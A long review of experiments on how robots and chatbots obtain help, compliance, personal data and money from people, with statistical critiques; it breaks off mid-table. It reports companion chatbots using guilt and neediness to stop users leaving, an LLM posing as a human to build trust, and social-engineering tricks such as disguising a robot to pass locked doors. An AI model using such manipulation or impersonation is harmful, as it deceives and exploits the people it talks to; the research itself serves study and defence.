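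In *When a Robot's Group Membership Matters*, Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2013) put 45 people either in the same group as the robot NAO or in a different one, based on a feature with no social meaning. People in NAO's group evaluated it more positively and anthropomorphised it more. The researchers measured anthropomorphism using reaction times, which are harder to adjust out of politeness than ratings. National reputation cannot explain these results. But people in NAO's group were also more willing to interact with robots in general, most of which had no group, so perhaps being grouped with NAO just made the session more pleasant.

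In *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, De Jong, Hortensius and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments that put 361 people in arbitrary teams for a competitive reaction-time game. In all four, people felt more empathy for players on their own team and took more pleasure in the other team's misfortunes. The bias was similar for human and robot players, and it depended on how strongly people identified with their team. This is good evidence that a team label can change what people feel about a robot. It is less certain that they then help it more, because empathy did not predict how much people helped the robot EDDIE.

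The evidence about trust is weaker. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Salek Shahrezaie, Anima and Feil-Seifer asked students in Nevada about their national origin and had each listen to two NAO robots. First a blue robot talked about a dish from the student's region, such as kebab for the Middle East or biryani for South Asia, and then a red one talked about bread. The students then chose one robot to pick a snack for them, which the researchers treated as a sign of trust.

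Of the 16 students whose data the researchers used, 10 chose the blue robot. A split at least this uneven would have occurred about 45% of the time if the students had chosen at random. Students who felt more similar to the robot also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.67), but they answered both questions in the same questionnaire. The tests that the paper presents as comparisons between the robots actually compare the students' ratings with the midpoint of the scale.

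The blue robot always spoke first, and its talk was livelier. It recommended restaurants in Reno, while the red robot discussed industrial yeast and additives. The blue robot also never claimed to come from the student's region. One student who chose it to pick a snack explained, "I love kebab, and I miss it." Missing a food is a good reason for that choice, but it doesn't show that the student saw the robot as a compatriot.

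### Points for Maik and Malik

Häring, Kuchenbrandt and André (2014), in *Would you like to play with me?*, measured behaviour as well as ratings. They had 38 Germans play a card game with two NAO robots at once. One robot, Maik, had a German name and flag, and the other, Malik, had an Arab name and an Egyptian flag. Participants believed that German students had programmed Maik and Egyptian students had programmed Malik, but both robots followed a script and were equally generous to the participant.

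In each round, one player drew an adjective, the other two each offered a noun to go with it, and the first player gave a point to whoever had offered the better noun. Each participant had seven points to divide between the robots. Half the participants had Maik as their partner and could enter a lottery for 50 euros if their own points and Maik's together came to more than twice Malik's. The other half played under the same rule with Malik as their partner and Maik as their competitor. Because the robots' choices were fixed, participants had to give their partner at least four of their seven points to qualify.

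People who had Maik as their partner gave it 1.71 more points than Malik on average. People who had Malik as their partner gave it 0.90 more than Maik. Häring and colleagues conclude that people cooperated more with the in-group robot, because 1.71 is significantly above the necessary lead of one point and 0.90 does not differ from it. However, this doesn't test whether the two leads differ from each other. The published standard deviations allow a direct comparison:

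t = (1.71 − 0.90) / √(1.21²/17 + 1.77²/20) = 1.64

A difference of this size could be chance (p ≈ .11). The experiment therefore gives only a hint that people favoured Maik.

Häring and colleagues also suggest that people risked losing the game for Maik's sake, because a partner with enough points would overtake them. But the participant always received eight points from the robots, and the partner always received three from the other robot. The partner therefore needed six of the participant's seven points to overtake them, and Maik received between four and five on average, so giving Maik an extra point involved little sacrifice.

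The ratings differed even less. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave Maik 4.84 for competence and Malik 4.58 (p = .08). They rated both robots low for having a mind, giving Maik 2.22 and Malik 2.06 (p = .05). The gap was much smaller than one might expect from the one-letter difference between Armin and Arman, perhaps because participants could see two identical robots behaving in the same way.

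Working with Malik did not make people feel closer to it than competing against it did, although cooperation between human groups often reduces prejudice. Conversation may work better. *'Human-Robot (Fast) Friendship' as a Tool to Improve Attitudes Towards Robots* (2026) reports that building a friendship with a robot improved people's attitudes towards robots by increasing trust and then sympathy, compared with having no contact or just being in the same room. If so, a machine that can talk to someone at length may have less need to share that person's nationality. But the research measured attitudes, not whether people helped.

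### Quieter noise for robot teammates

The strongest behavioural evidence comes from experiments in which people decided whom to hurt. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) tested 81 students in New Mexico, four at a time, splitting them into two teams, each with two people and two robots. The people and robots on a team wore armbands of the same colour. The teams competed at guessing the prices of items such as couches and watches.

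After each round, a player from the winning team decided how loud a blast of noise each of the eight players would hear, including themselves. No two players could receive the same volume, so sparing one player meant a louder blast for another. The experimenter told participants that the robots disliked noise about as much as people did. Each participant was unknowingly playing alone against simulated answers, and nobody heard a blast above 100 decibels.

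Participants chose quieter blasts of noise for their own team than for the other team, and quieter blasts for people than for robots. Team membership mattered more, so they chose quieter blasts for robots on their own team than for people on the other team. This was true even when the robots were iRobot Creates, which have the faceless body of a robot vacuum cleaner and beeped instead of speaking.

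Fraune also asked participants to rate the players on scales from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Human teammate | Robot teammate | Human opponent | Robot opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 6.20 | 5.64 | 5.57 | 5.32 |
| Feeling like part of a group with them | 5.41 | 4.49 | 3.73 | 3.59 |
| Player's capacity for experience, such as pain and pleasure | 5.66 | 3.67 | 5.46 | 3.92 |

People liked their robot teammates about as much as their human opponents and thought the robots had much less capacity for experience. (The paper's text reports the opposite for experience, but its averages clearly show this result.) They still chose quieter noise for the robots than for the humans. The armbands seem to have changed how people treated the robots without making people like them more than the opponents. This supports the idea that a group cue can affect behaviour directly. It also means that small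 differences in liking don't rule out larger differences in treatment.

Retaliation might explain part of the gap, because the computer made opponents' blasts louder on average than teammates' blasts. But in an earlier experiment, Fraune found a gap of about the same size before participants heard any noise from other players. The participants may also have worried less about hurting people than the result suggests. When asked specifically about the noise, they did not rate it as more painful for human opponents than for robot teammates.

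Sparing a robot some noise is still different from working for it, because people had to assign all the volumes anyway and favouring a robot took no extra time. The game was also a contest, so people had a reason to take sides that they lack when a robot asks for directions in the street.

### Gender labels and accents

Gender is another group identity that a label can give a machine. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, with 402 people in the UK, also varied whether the partner was labelled male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. Women cooperated more with partners labelled female, but the effect was weaker when the partner was an AI agent. Sharing a gender with the partner made no detectable difference for men.

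Gender labels also affect how people expect a partner to behave. Participants tended to exploit AI agents labelled female and distrust those labelled male more than humans with the same labels. A female label could therefore gain an AI agent some cooperation from women but also make other people more likely to exploit it.

Matching a robot's gender to the person's may not be the right approach. Häring and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Siegel, Breazeal and Norton in which, contrary to what shared membership would predict, people rated a robot of the opposite gender more positively than one of their own and tended to treat it better.

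A talking machine could also suggest a shared home region through its accent or dialect, without claiming anything a listener could challenge. Häring and colleagues name voice among the cues that designers should consider, but their experiment used names and flags, so it doesn't show whether a local accent brings more help. The effect of an accent would also be hard to interpret, because people understand a familiar accent more easily and might help more simply because they understood the request.

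### When an in-group robot disagrees

Claiming membership can also backfire. People often judge a badly behaved member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who behaves just as badly, because the member makes the whole group look bad. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect, and Steain and colleagues tested whether it applies to robots.

In one experiment, first-year psychology students at Western Sydney University tried to follow an object hidden under one of three moving cups on a screen. Two NAO robots sat beside each student and offered their own answers. The experimenter said that one robot, "Psyc bot", used an algorithm from cognitive psychologists at the students' own university, and that the other, "Eng bot", used one from engineers in Cape Town. In fact, a hidden operator controlled both. The researchers measured trust by how often students changed their answer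 to one that a robot had suggested.

The 18 students in the first experiment favoured the in-group robot. Loyalty may not have been the only reason, because they had heard that Psyc bot's algorithm used insights into how human vision works, which sounds useful for a visual task. In the second experiment, with 72 students, the researchers also varied how warm and competent the robots seemed. The students viewed a disagreeable in-group robot less favourably than a disagreeable out-group one. The better reputation of Psyc bot's algorithm cannot easily explain this, unless students were disappointed because they had expected more from it.

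The robots' warmth made no detectable difference. Students were significantly more likely to trust the robots when both robots disagreed with them and gave the same answer. Agreement from the out-group robot could therefore make the in-group robot more convincing.

People may hold a machine to a higher standard if it claims a shared background to get help. A robot that introduces itself as a fellow student and then keeps asking for favours may annoy people more than one that claims no shared background. However, Steain and colleagues measured reactions to disagreement, and people may be more patient with a request than with a contradiction.

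### Whether the group or the benefit matters

Group cues can also suggest who will benefit from the help. Participants thought that German students had programmed Maik, so a point for Maik may have felt like a point for those students. In the Max Planck experiments on sharing money, people were more generous to a machine when they knew that another person would benefit.

People may also favour a robot teammate because it is useful to them, so some of what looks like loyalty to the group could be an interest in winning. In Fraune's experiment, participants who found their robot teammates more useful gave them quieter blasts (a correlation of −0.33). Blast volume had a similar correlation with feelings of group cohesion (−0.26). Neither correlation shows what caused the quieter blasts, and a useful teammate may itself make the team feel more cohesive.

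A robot's group may therefore matter less than whether a person benefits from the help, but these experiments do not compare the two directly. In a better test, a robot with either a local or a foreign name would ask people to label pictures, either for a hospital or for no stated purpose. If the name affected how much people helped only when the robot gave no purpose, they were probably using it to guess who would benefit.

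No published experiment seems to have given a machine a shared nationality, home region or team and then measured how much unpaid work people did for it. The Munich experiment measured unpaid work, but EDDIE claimed only a shared mood. Salek Shahrezaie and colleagues describe the closest experiment on shared background, in which a robot talked with people about favourite foods to create a bond. The researchers hypothesised that the bond would affect whether people helped the robot when others bullied it, but the results did not support this. However, a favourite food is a weaker tie than a nationality, and confronting a bully is much harder than labelling a picture.

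## How the size of the request and the setting change the answer

In different experiments, robots have asked people to give up their turn in a lift, do 80 minutes of clerical work, reveal their date of birth, and let the robot through a locked door. People are presumably less likely to agree to a request that takes more effort or carries more risk. Holding a door open for a robot takes only a few seconds, but it may let a hidden camera or a bomb into the building.

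### Half a minute at a lift

In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) showed 335 people online a first-person video in which a delivery robot joined them at a lift too small for both. Participants imagined that they were in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping. Practice rounds had shown them that letting the robot go first meant waiting in front of the screen for 30 seconds. They then said what they would do, so the results are stated intentions, though the wait made them a little less hypothetical than usual.

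In the first round the robot said nothing, and 34% to 48% of people, depending on the group, would have let it go first. In the second round it either appealed ("Would you please let me go first?") or gave a command ("Let me go first!"), and 50% to 83% would have. The request may not explain the whole increase, because everyone met the silent robot first and both requests came with the reason that the food would get cold.

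Politeness probably helps, although Babel and colleagues conclude that the appeal was more acceptable than the command but no more effective. They compared the two in three pairs of groups, which differed in what people expected of the robot and what it did next. The appeal did better each time (83% against 65%, 68% against 50%, and 62% against 56%), but with only about 110 people in each pair, none of the differences was statistically significant. Assuming groups of equal size, pooling the three pairs gives about 71% for the appeal and 57% for the command, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ .01).

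The 83% figure came from people who had read that the robot was programmed to be dominant and would not always give way to humans. Babel and colleagues take this as a sign that service robots would work better if people stopped seeing them as inferior. A simpler explanation is that people who already expect a robot to go first lose little by agreeing.

The researchers also asked how participants would treat a human delivery worker who behaved the same way. In three of the six groups, significantly more people would have given way to the human (for example, 72% against 50%). However, participants had seen the robot but only imagined the human.

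### A questionnaire with 300 questions

*A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) tested a request for dull work. Forty-four students in Israel did a short computer test. The researcher then told them that the experiment was over and left to fetch the approval for their course credit. While they waited, a wheeled service table rolled in with a tablet displaying an invitation to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. They could stop after every 25 questions. A hidden operator steered the table, which never spoke.

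The table was 95 cm high for half the students and 132 cm high for the other half. Similar numbers of students took the tablet from the short table (17 of 22) and the tall one (15 of 22), but they answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short table and 80.6 for the tall one. Faber and colleagues report p = .05 for this difference, but their F value of 4.00 corresponds to about .052, so the result narrowly misses the usual threshold and needs repeating.

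Height tends to increase compliance among people, so the result suggests that what makes a person persuasive will not necessarily work for a robot. Students felt less discomfort with the short table (1.87 against 2.74 on a nine-point scale) but did not find it warmer. Faber and colleagues suggest that it may have seemed vulnerable or childlike, though they found no evidence of this.

The experiment cannot show how much of the students' work was due to the robot, because no group received the same request from a person or found the tablet already in the room. The students also had to wait in an armchair for their credit, so they gave up very little by doing the first few pages. Those who helped mostly said they wanted to be helpful or were curious, and those who refused or stopped early gave practical reasons such as an exam.

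There is less evidence on touch. Faber and colleagues cite *A hug from a robot encourages prosocial behavior* (Shiomi, Nakata and colleagues, 2017) among the research that links a robot's emotional behaviour to compliance. If a hug does help, only machines with a body can use this method.

### Orders to keep working

Authority can get people to help a robot even if they don't pity it or feel they owe it anything. People obey an order because whoever gives it seems entitled to give it, and they may resent both the order and the person.

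In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), participants at the University of Manitoba changed the extensions of image files by hand, supposedly to produce data for a machine learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. If they tried to stop, the experimenter urged them on with four increasingly firm lines, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue". The experimenter was an actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and NAO, a 58 cm tall robot with a childlike voice, for the other half. A hidden operator chose the robot's words.

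*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers, reports that 46% of participants continued for the full 80 minutes when the robot was in charge, compared with 86% when the human was. Many argued with the robot or proposed compromises, and some carried on even though they suspected it was broken.

The experiment had no group that worked without urging, so the 46% may include people who would have stayed anyway. It is also unclear whose authority the participants obeyed. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers as saying that people may shift the authority from the robot to a person. If so, the robot's authority came from the university, and a robot sent by a stranger would lack such authority unless it convincingly claimed to represent someone important.

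A later study, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), supports this reading. About half of the participants again kept going after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the kind of robot or of whether it seemed autonomous, and they suggest that its perceived authority matters more.

People can also obey without doing much work. In a 2025 experiment by Konrad Maj and colleagues in Poland, 63% obeyed the humanoid robot Pepper and 75% obeyed a human, according to SWPS University. People supervised by the robot renamed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for those supervised by the human. They also took 82 seconds per file instead of 23. This gap is much larger than the difference in files renamed would suggest, perhaps because a few very slow participants raised the average. Staying but working slowly is an easy way to resist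 a supervisor, and researchers who only count who stayed would miss it.

Authority may even make a robot less persuasive when people are free to ignore it. Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* describes an experiment by Shane Saunderson in which Pepper offered people suggestions during a series of tasks. Saunderson introduced it as their peer in half the tasks. According to Faber and colleagues, people followed the peer more readily than the authority figure. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that Pepper persuaded about 25% of men and 45% of women in what appears to be the authority role. Saunderson's participants could silently ignore a suggestion, whereas people in Manitoba who wanted to leave had to argue with the robot first.

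Authority can also lead people to do things they consider wrong. In an experiment in Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, a very humanlike robot made socially inappropriate requests. Most participants realised the requests were wrong but eventually obeyed, and held the robot morally responsible. Being able to blame the robot may have made obeying easier.

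### Personal details and a bet

Giving away personal information takes almost no effort, but it may harm the person later. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (2018), Aroyo, Rea and colleagues copied the way human attackers collect information about a target, build trust, and then exploit that trust. They had 61 people in Italy play a treasure hunt with iCub, a humanoid robot with a childlike face.

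Before the game, iCub made three to five minutes of small talk, which participants had not expected. Between jokes, it asked for their date and place of birth, the name of their boss, their partner's and pets' names and their Facebook username. The researchers took most of the questions from the ones websites use for password resets. According to the thesis, 92% of participants answered everything. Participants rated the questions as not very intrusive (2.4 out of 7), and five said they felt more open with the robot because a machine has no hidden motives.

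These answers probably didn't feel risky. Participants had signed a consent form with a promise to protect their data, and at least two weeks earlier they had filled in questionnaires about their age, family and work. They were repeating some of this to a robot that belonged to the same institute. The same robot asked everyone the same questions, and there was no comparison group questioned by a person or a form. The experiment therefore shows that people will tell a robot such things in a laboratory, but not that a robot is better than a person or a form at finding them out.

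During the hunt, participants had 20 minutes to find five hidden plastic eggs for a prize of €7.50. The robot gave accurate hints whenever they touched its chest, and they nearly always looked where it pointed. It then offered the 37 who had found all five a bet. If they found a sixth egg, they would win €15, and if not, they would lose everything. The robot added, "I think you should give it a try!"

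All 37 participants accepted the bet, and 16 won. At that rate the bet was worth about €6.50 on average, a euro less than the prize they already had. They couldn't have known this, and finding five eggs in a row with reliable help gave them some reason to feel confident. They were also risking money they had only just won. Sixteen of the 37 were among the most risk-averse people in the study. The robot may have persuaded them, or the offer may simply have been attractive. A group that received the same offer from a robot that gave no advice would have helped to separate these explanations.

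Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, tested disclosure with only five people, who thought they were evaluating Pepper's Dutch. A hidden operator steered the conversation towards useful facts and got an average of one personal fact per minute. In one exchange, Pepper said it was sorry that it had no legs and could not cycle, asked whether the participant had a car, and then asked whether it was their first car. It soon got their date of birth too. The remark about having no legs gave Pepper a small backstory and made an odd question seem like the natural next step.

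The same researchers recruited four people in a public library for what was supposedly training as office cleaners. Pepper gave them a list of chores that included plugging a stray USB stick into a laptop, a common way to infect a computer, and opening a sealed envelope to show the robot its contents. All four plugged in the stick and three opened the envelope. Wolfert and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have been obeying the experimenter, with the robot relaying the instructions. Neither test had a control group.

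### Letting a robot through a locked door

Tests at real doors are more informative because the people who met the robot had not signed up for an experiment. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the swipe-card entrances of two Harvard dormitories. Signs at the doors told students not to let others in behind them, and less than a week earlier an email had warned them about thieves who got in that way. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which asked people as they approached, "Hello! Would you let me in?"

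Three of 16 people on their own let the robot in. Others walked past, and one backed away and used another entrance about 20 metres away. When the robot was inside and asked to be let out, 4 of 10 people helped. Booth and colleagues conclude that people were as likely to help in either direction, but the groups are too small to show that. The data are compatible with anything from 15 percentage points less help for a robot leaving to 57 points more.

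In another version, the robot carried a box of cookies with the logo of an invented company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. This time, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. By the same calculation as for favours, the disguise would get about 570 more people per 1,000 to comply, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 310 to 840. That is about twice the gain from NAO's plea to stay switched on, and the robot had not done anyone a favour or shown distress.

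The disguise gave people an explanation for the robot's presence. Many who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, and nobody gave this as a reason when it carried cookies. The danger of opening the door was the same in both cases, but it probably seemed smaller when the robot had an ordinary job. Context appears to have a similar effect on requests for personal data. In *Evaluating Peoples Perception of Trust and Privacy based on Robots Appearance*, which asked people to show a robot their identity documents, the context helped them infer the robot's role and judge how sensitive the information was.

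Wolfert and colleagues saw the same pattern in Ghent, where Pepper waited at the entrance to secured offices above a library. The staff had strict instructions not to let anyone in. Of the 20 people Pepper asked to hold the door, 8 did, 8 ignored it, and 4 challenged it and refused. The researchers then dressed it as a pizza delivery robot and tried again around lunchtime, and it got in every time in about a dozen attempts. The pizza also kept its hands full, which gave people an obvious reason to hold the door. But the researchers changed the costume and the time of day together and, unlike Booth's group, did not assign people to the two versions at random.

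Neither study tested a human stranger at the same door, so they don't show whether robots get in more easily than people do. Booth and colleagues cite American tests from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Airports and dormitories are very different, but that success rate would clearly be hard for a robot to exceed.

Some people helped the robot without trusting it. In 15 encounters, somebody said that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway, perhaps because they assumed that somebody else would deal with the danger. Booth and colleagues describe every successful entry as overtrust, an unfounded belief that the robot is harmless, which doesn't fit these cases. Part of the pattern may come from the interviews, because the researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked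 people who had refused why they refused. The first question prompts people to list even passing fears.

### Whether a higher cost lowers compliance

The table puts the requests roughly in order of what they could cost a person.

| Study | Request | Compliance with the robot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babel and colleagues | Wait for the next lift (stated intention) | 50–83% | Silent robot, appeal or command, imagined human |
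| Faber and colleagues | Start a 300-question form | 32 of 44 | Short or tall robot |
| Cormier and colleagues | Rename files for 80 minutes | 46% | Human experimenter |
| Aroyo and colleagues | Answer all the personal questions | 92% | None |
| Aroyo and colleagues | Bet €7.50 | 37 of 37 | None |
| Wolfert and colleagues | Plug in a stray USB stick | 4 of 4 | None |
| Wolfert and colleagues | Open a secured door | 8 of 20 plain, all of about 12 with pizza | Disguise, without random assignment |
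| Booth and colleagues | Open a dormitory door to a robot (people alone) | 3 of 16 plain, 16 of 21 with cookies | Disguise, with random assignment |

Compliance does not fall steadily down the table. Nearly everybody agreed to the riskiest laboratory requests, while many people refused to give up half a minute at a lift. The type of participant seems to matter more than the size of the request. Volunteers in a study can reasonably assume that the researchers will not let a robot harm them, so they could see no risk in plugging in the USB stick. A student on the way home has no such assurance. Three of the four highest rates in the table also come from experiments without a comparison group, which makes it hardest to tell how much the robot contributed.

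Experiments that changed only the size of the request show its effect more clearly. When James recruited volunteers in Goslar, 25% of one group agreed to help for two hours a week for two years, and 51% of the other group agreed to help at a single two-hour event. The larger request involved about a hundred times as many hours, and the agreement rate was about half as high. Some people answered at random, which may have hidden part of the drop.

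Booth and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people were less likely to do what a household robot asked if they could not undo it. The robot made strange requests, such as asking people to throw away somebody's letters or pour orange juice into a flowerpot.

People do seem less likely to help when a request involves more effort or risk, but they respond to the effort and risk they can see. An attacker can make a dangerous request look harmless, as the cookies did, more easily than a legitimate robot can make 80 minutes of renaming files feel short.

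### Groups and bystanders

The presence of other people also affects whether someone helps a robot, but in opposite directions in different studies. At Harvard, 10 of 14 groups let the plain robot in, compared with 3 of 16 people on their own. Larger groups were also more willing to open the door in Ghent. By contrast, Liu, Korbanka and colleagues (2025), in *The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that people were less likely to help a robot in need when others were present. They ran two preregistered experiments, with 401 and 616 people. In the second, which used videos, the presence of others reduced people's stated intention to help robots and humans by about the same amount.

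This is the bystander effect, which psychologists first studied in human emergencies. Each person feels less responsible because somebody else could act. The two experiments are far larger than the door tests, but they appear in a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and the second did not measure actual help.

Part of the difference between the results arises because most of the Harvard groups were pairs, and a pair lets the robot in if either member opens the door. If each person had a 19% chance of doing so independently, a pair would let it in 34% of the time. That is well below the 71% that Booth and colleagues observed, so people must also have behaved differently when they were together.

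Shared responsibility could explain both results. Nobody in a crowd would feel personally responsible for rescuing a robot, so fewer people would help. Groups might be more likely to let a robot through a locked door because no member feels fully to blame. One student in a group at Harvard asked the robot whether it had a swipe card. The robot repeated its request without answering, and the group let it in.

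The groups also arrived together, whereas bystanders may be strangers, and many laughed at the robot and filmed it. One woman admitted that she let the cookie robot in only so she could share the video. Friends may open a door because it makes a good story, a motive that would weaken as robots became ordinary.

If groups let a robot through a locked door more readily than a person alone does because they share the blame, groups of strangers should do so too. If people are mainly entertaining their friends, only groups who know each other should. None of these experiments compared friends with strangers at the same door.

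## Chat systems that draw money, time and unpaid work from people

Most of the robots in these experiments worked from a short list of prepared lines. A chat system built on a language model writes a new reply to every message, so it can fit its story to the listener, for example by telling a nurse that it dreads night shifts too. It can keep up an acquaintance for weeks and ask how someone's driving test went. It can also hold thousands of conversations at once, while a robot in the street can hold one.

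These advantages affect different parts of a simple product:

total obtained = people approached × share who agree × average amount each gives

A chat system could persuade more people to give, and to give more, by tailoring its story to each person or building a long acquaintance with them. It can also reach more people by running many conversations at once. Researchers have measured little of this directly. The main experiments on money, compliance and time did not compare a tailored story with a standard one. One varied the length of the acquaintance, but only between 5 and 15 minutes. The evidence on scale comes mostly from interviews with people who have worked in the fraud industry.

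### Money for a charity

The best evidence that a chatbot can get people to give money comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 2,888 people recruited online each had a text conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, and others to one of 18 professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children.

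The canvassers were probably skilled fundraisers, since their firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the most successful.

On average, people gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain (95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts.

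The money went to Save the Children, not the AI, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can be a good fundraiser, but not that people will give money to a machine or for its sake. In the games described earlier, people were less generous when they knew their partner was a machine and more generous when they knew a person would benefit. Raising money for a children's charity without identifying the fundraiser therefore favors giving. A fraudster could create the same conditions by inventing a charity and hiding the machine.

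The stakes were also low because participants were giving away money they had just received. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them a new £1 bonus and the same choice. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave. That would be a problem for a charity that wants regular donors, but not for someone who needs only one payment.

Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. They tried no other approach to donations, so the result does not show that facts work better than guilt or pity. Afterwards, participants rated how much their partner had used each of seven tactics, and rated the AI higher on all of them. The gap was largest for helping participants plan how to act (15.0 points on a 100-point scale), followed by leading them towards bigger commitments (12.6) and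 explaining the effect of a donation (10.3). The researchers caution that people who feel convinced may rate every tactic highly.

In three related experiments on political opinions, the AI was more persuasive than both champion debaters and canvassers. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received coaching. This suggests that the AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it supplied.

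Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening changed opinions no more than those who said they relied on facts. This is a small reason to doubt that tailoring a story matters much, though the persuaders chose and described their own approaches. The results also may not apply to donations. The researchers did not repeat the speed limit in the charity experiment, and they cite earlier work in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

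The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). People therefore cannot rely on noticing that something sounds wrong to protect themselves from a dishonest fundraiser.

A typical conversation about the charity lasted ten minutes, so using the AI saved about £23 of a canvasser's time at £140 an hour. But the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2 for those ten minutes, which is more than nine times what the AI added to the average donation. Outside a study, a fundraiser has to get people to stay and talk without being paid, which is a problem for any AI agent that approaches strangers.

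### A week of conversation, then a request

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster builds a friendship or romance by text message over weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could build trust with a victim as well as a person could.

The researchers told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two people over seven days and should spend at least 15 minutes a day writing to each. One was an AI posing as a human, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both followed the same general plan of friendly, platonic support. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

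These 22 participants trusted the AI more than the human overall (p = .007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = .004). They did not see the AI as significantly more reliable (p = .076). They sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI and the rest to the human.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% of the 22 volunteers did so for the AI and 18% for the human, or roughly ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but do not report a test. Because everyone received both requests, significance depends on how many people complied with both. On these counts, the difference is significant at the usual .05 level only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI (p = .03). If one of them did not, p rises to .07.

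The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and they gave different reasons, so some volunteers may simply have found one app more useful. The trust scores are better evidence than the installations, though they come from the same small group.

Volunteers described the AI partner as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". Unlike a person, a language model can show constant interest in someone's day without getting tired. However, Gressel and colleagues point out that the human partners lacked the months of practice that real fraudsters have, as well as the desperation of people whom criminals force to do this work.

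The experiment cannot show how much the week of acquaintance contributed, because nobody received the request on the first day. Its participants had also agreed at the start to write every day, whereas a real fraudster loses most targets much earlier. And installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money to a stranger.

The volunteers believed that both partners were people, so those who installed the AI's app thought a new friend had asked them to. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," one of them said afterwards. The result is evidence about an AI impersonating a person, and it does not show how people would have treated an openly artificial partner like the chatbot Jamie.

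The most direct evidence on scale comes from the same paper, for which Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in Southeast Asian scam compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% of the workers only contacted targets and built trust, mostly by following scripts. All 34 people asked about AI said their operation used language models daily, mainly to translate and draft messages. A minority described small trials in which one worker used a model to keep several conversations going at once.

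None of the interviewees had seen a model build trust entirely on its own. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than a language model, and that senior staff always handled the final request for money themselves. Automating the fraud at scale was therefore still mostly a prospect when the interviews ended in 2025.

### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people stay. People often say goodbye to the chatbot before leaving, as they would to a person, which gives it a last chance to keep them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records, rising to more than half among some of the longest conversations.

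They then said goodbye 200 times to chatbots on each of six popular apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, neediness or another emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to support wellbeing, never used these tactics. A language model wrote the user's side of each conversation. The goodbye came after only four exchanges, so the tactics did not depend on a long relationship.

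De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the companies intended this. Developers might have instructed the chatbots to keep people talking, or the chatbots might have learned the behavior in training. The study recorded no cases for Flourish, which shows that a companion app doesn't have to behave this way.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on those from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. They received a small payment for any extra time but did not know this beforehand. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

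| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
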